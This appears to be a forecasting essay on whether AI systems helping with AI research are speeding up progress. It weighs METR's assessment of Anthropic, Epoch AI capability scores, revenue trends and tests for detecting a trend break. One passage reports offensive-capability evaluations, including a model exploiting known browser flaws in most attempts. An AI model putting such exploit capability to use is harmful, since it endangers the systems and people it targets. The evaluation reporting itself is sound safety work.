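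New hires, better data or a research breakthrough might also explain faster progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's view that such factors may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this reasoning properly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

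Doubling the speed of progress is different from self-sustaining acceleration. A fixed amount of help from AI would raise the rate of progress once, while strong enough feedback would keep raising it. One year of faster progress is too short to show which is happening. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, but CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also quotes METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

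### Do public scores show a new break?

GPT-6 Astra's ECI score, 166 in Epoch AI's September analysis, was close to the post-2024 trend. This does not rule out a new break, because Epoch fit the trend to models released up to June 2026, so the slope already partly includes any acceleration that began in late 2025.

A simpler check compares growth before and after October 2025, when METR's acceleration begins. The rates below are calculated from Epoch AI's scores for the first and last model in each period.

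| Models | ECI points per year before | ECI points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from any developer | 12.8 (o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro) | 17.3 (GPT-5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra) | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's public models | 12.9 (Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 (Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5) | 1.7 |

These ratios agree surprisingly well with METR's, but they are fragile. Moving the dividing line for all developers by six weeks, from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, lowers the ratio from 1.4 to 1.2. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on Fable 5, which scored nearly five points more than a model the company had released 12 days earlier. By mid-September, the company's best public score had risen only 1.5 points further.

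In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster rise. If he is right, data on public models will show a break in the trend only after a delay, and might not show it at all while companies withhold their best models.

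Progress on individual skills can also speed up while the overall index stays on trend. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, models in 2026 scored above the earlier trend. OpenAI's results also suggest faster progress. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code through known browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra about two months earlier.

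Revenue is a less reliable sign of acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which would happen even if neither company's growth rate changed.

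Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September of a drastic acceleration, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Ramez Naam based his reply on the slower progress that OpenAI measured on its own research tasks. The two claims could both be true, since Anthropic's fast growth is on well-specified tasks, while Naam's evidence concerns work that is harder to define and check.

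### Faster research without broader ability

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful elsewhere. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop of AI improving AI to accelerate. AI might therefore become extremely good at programming, mathematics and making training cheaper while improving at an ordinary pace on messier work.

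Yann LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, faster research could bring language models to their limit sooner. It could also help researchers find the different method he thinks they need, since AI systems can write code and run experiments for approaches unlike their own. His view gives more reason to doubt that AI systems doing AI research would lead directly to human-level AI than to expect the ECI to slow soon.

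The trend could also slow for reasons unrelated to the technology. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 and stopped more of it in September after safety incidents. Amodei called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and US President Donald Trump opposed, according to The Indian Express. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year.

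At the recent rate, a two-week pause in all progress would leave ECI scores about half a point below trend, too little to notice. A six-month pause would leave them seven points below and might look like a ceiling. Forecasters would have to check whether developers had run out of improvements or had stopped looking for them.

### How large and how long a deviation would count

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for the score of the next record-setting model, which runs from 166.2 to 176.4 for 1 January 2027. The table shows when the best score would leave this interval if growth changed just after GPT-6 Astra, assuming the interval's bounds keep rising at the same rate after 1 January 2027.

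| Growth from September 2026 (ECI points per year) | Time until the best score leaves the interval |
|---|---|
| 28, twice the recent rate | 5 months |
| 20, 1.4 times the recent rate | 20 months |
| 7, half the recent rate | 8 months |
| 0 | 4 months |

One score outside the interval should not count as a break, because about one in ten would fall outside by chance even if the trend continued. Companies also release models in bursts, and one strong model can move the record for months. A reasonable test would require record-setting scores to stay outside the interval for at least six months. It would also require a line fitted to the new models to have a slope of more than 21 points a year or less than 7, which are one and a half times the recent rate and half of it. If progress stopped completely, there would be no new models to fit, so the first condition would have to be enough.

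Under this rule, forecasters would need about 11 months to confirm that progress had doubled in speed. By then the best model would be about 13 points above the old trend, or nearly a year ahead of it. If progress sped up to only 1.4 times its old speed, METR's estimate for all developers, it would never meet the slope condition, although models would be two years ahead after five years. Governments that cannot wait for confirmation would need the scores of unreleased models, which only the companies and the evaluators they give access to can see.
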